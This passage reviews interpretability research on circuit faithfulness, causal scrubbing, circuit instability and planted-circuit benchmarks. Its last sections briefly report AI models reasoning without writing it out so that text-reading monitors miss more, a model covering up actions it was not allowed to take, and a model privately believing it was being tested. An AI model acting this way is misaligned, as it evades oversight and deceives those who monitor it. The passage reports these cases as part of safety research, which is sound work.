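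The test was also stricter than the ones the circuits had originally passed. In the usual IOI data, a prompt and its corrupted partner share an object and place, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let everything differ. They defend this choice, and it seems fair if the circuit is meant to do the task alone. But part of the divergence may come from activity about a different object or place, which the circuit was never meant to supply.

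The worst IOI cases often involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. Kisses and necklaces are two of the eight objects, so they appear in about a quarter of the prompts. Reporting only the average would have hidden this pattern even in an exhaustive run. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt, and the circuit tended to predict that prompt's parameter "file".

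The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. These cases had a late starting year, such as 94, and a corrupted prompt with an early one, such as 01. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the five years from 95 to 99, and the circuit spreads its own evenly over the 98 years from 02 to 99, the divergence is ln(98/5), or about 3. The divergence is this large even though the circuit gives some probability to every year that the model does.

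Whether such a case counts as a failure depends on the measure. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) distinguishes *soft* faithfulness, the ratio of the circuit's score to the model's, from *hard* faithfulness, which requires the circuit to predict the same next word as the model. The ten worst greater-than cases all pass the hard test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether to use logit differences, KL divergence or accuracy. It uses two of the three.

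Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated that 1,049 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, using the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. Their million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so they cautiously count the pairs as 1,000 samples. Up to 1% of all pairs could still exceed the bound, and the method doesn't limit by how much.

### Errors that cancel

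An average can also hide a completely wrong explanation, even when taken over every input. *Causal scrubbing*, a test developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, randomly swaps all the activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable. If the explanation is right, the network's average loss should stay the same.

Suppose a faulty XOR network outputs its first input bit, a, and someone claims that it outputs the second, b. If that were true, a would be irrelevant, so the test replaces a with 0 or 1 at random and leaves b unchanged.

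| a, b | Correct answer | Network's output | Error | Error if a becomes 0 | Error if a becomes 1 | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The network's average error is 0.5 both before and after the swaps, so the false claim passes with a perfect score. More data wouldn't help, because the table already contains every input and every allowed swap. Looking at each row separately would reveal the problem, because the error changes by 0.5 in every row.

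Researchers who tested causal scrubbing on hand-built computations found this example and a less extreme one. Their second network adds four numbers and gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1, and under the false explanation the network ignores it. Replacing that number with the one from a random input leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time, so the average error is still 2.

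Both networks make mistakes, so swaps can improve some answers and worsen others, and these effects can cancel out. In a network with no errors, a swap can only keep an answer right or make it wrong. Cancellation is therefore less of a concern for the networks that perform addition or combine permutations perfectly than for language models. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of IOI prompts right.

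The simplest remedy is to compare the network's outputs before and after the swaps on each input, using KL divergence, instead of comparing two averages. KL divergence is never negative, so prompts with small divergences can lower the average but can't cancel out a large divergence on another prompt. A stricter tester could also report the worst swap that the explanation allows.

Some researchers defend averaging results over prompts. They argue that an explanation of why a model performs well overall shouldn't be rejected for leaving out random interference between parts of the network. But interference that does no net harm on one set of prompts may matter on another.

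### One task, several circuits

The 2024 studies mostly examined whether a published circuit was accurate, while later work tests whether different prompts for the same task use the same circuit.

Méloux and colleagues repeated automated circuit searches on resampled sets of prompts. On average, two circuits for the same task and model shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either, and the circuits were less stable in larger models. Some of this instability comes from the search method. Wu and colleagues improved a popular method, *EAP-IG*, which uses the model's gradients to estimate what effect replacing each connection would have. Their version gave circuits that were at least as stable, and often more so.

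They could not remove the variation between templates. When they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about singular and plural verbs, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, they used a circuit found on another prompt to change the model's activity in a way that should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Templates also affected the circuits for IOI and greater-than. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since nobody can list every template.

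Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a high average score can conceal a mixture. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using addition questions and an *entity-binding* task, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a fully corrupted run.

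| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

On each task, the mixed circuit scored at least as well as the circuit made for that task. Only 2% of its connections were absent from both single-task circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two. A researcher who had mistaken the mixed prompts for a single task would have seen two good scores and no sign of a problem.

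A circuit can also fail on variants of the task it was found on. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They tested 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that object and 0.27 on the eighth.

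Failure to transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. When only one circuit in a pair transfers, it may contain the other. The overlap in connections is only modest evidence of a difference, since the median was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Rai and colleagues treat the differences as hypotheses. They suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group.

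Other papers go further and find a circuit for a single prompt, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) does. *Query Circuits* (2025) applies the idea to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. A single run then covers the whole input domain, but the circuit explains only the answer to that prompt. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* instead keeps the broad claim and tests it on new sentences, using 27 sentence frames and 40 names held back from the original analysis. These sentences are still a sample, but they can reveal an explanation that works only for the templates used to find it.

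### Networks with a circuit planted in them

Nobody knows the right circuit in GPT-2, so even a perfect score on every prompt wouldn't show that a search had found it. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. An earlier tool, Tracr, turns a short program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, so the result is unlike any trained network.

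InterpBench contains 86 transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on the simplified IOI circuit. During training, Gupta and colleagues applied the same interchange interventions to the program and to the network, and penalised the network whenever the results differed. This penalty alone can miss activity outside the parts assigned to the program. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the part of the network assigned to it does so correctly, but two other parts output x and −x. These outputs cancel on every normal run and after every swap of the assigned part, so the penalty doesn't detect them. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swapped activity in a part that should have no role. In this example, swapping activity only in the part that outputs x would change the answer.

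The 16 networks in the main tests were trained until every swap on a random validation set gave the expected result, so the claim that each network uses its planted circuit was itself tested on a sample. The smallest validation sets had about 4,000 inputs, so by the 3/n rule up to 0.075% of inputs could still behave differently. Setting supposedly unused parts to zero changed some answers. Those parts may supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on, which swapping wouldn't reveal because the constant is the same in every run.

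On the benchmark, the search method ACDC, which tests connections by replacing their activity, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn what to keep. Earlier researchers had compared the two mainly on circuits found by hand and saw little difference. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, but a simpler version without the IG step did badly.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a test that methods should pass before anyone trusts them on large models. Each of its networks is tiny and performs one task, so a method that can't find the circuit there is unlikely to find one in a model with thousands of overlapping skills. Passing the test says much less about how a method will perform on large models. EAP-IG was among the best methods on InterpBench, but it merged addition and entity binding into one circuit in Llama. InterpBench couldn't have exposed that weakness because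 none of its networks performs two tasks.

A method that fails on these networks may not fail on ordinary language models. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of how the researchers trained them, and small gradients would make the simpler gradient methods work less well.

### What large laboratories do now

Researchers still publish circuits, but two of the largest interpretability teams no longer make complete explanation their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Nanda was also the first author of one of the most complete explanations anyone has produced, that of the modulus-113 network.

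Anthropic's team followed a year later, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on understanding networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading its text may miss more. The team also investigates what led a model to a particular decision in real incidents, such as attempts to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take.

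Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one of the newer tools. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers check important findings by other means, such as varying the prompt. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested.

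A description like this concerns one activation in one run, not an algorithm that should hold over a whole input domain, so there is no set of inputs to check it against. As with the probes that Geiger and colleagues tested, the information it identifies in the activation may have no effect on the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one test with a known solution, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given the tool did better than agents without it. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
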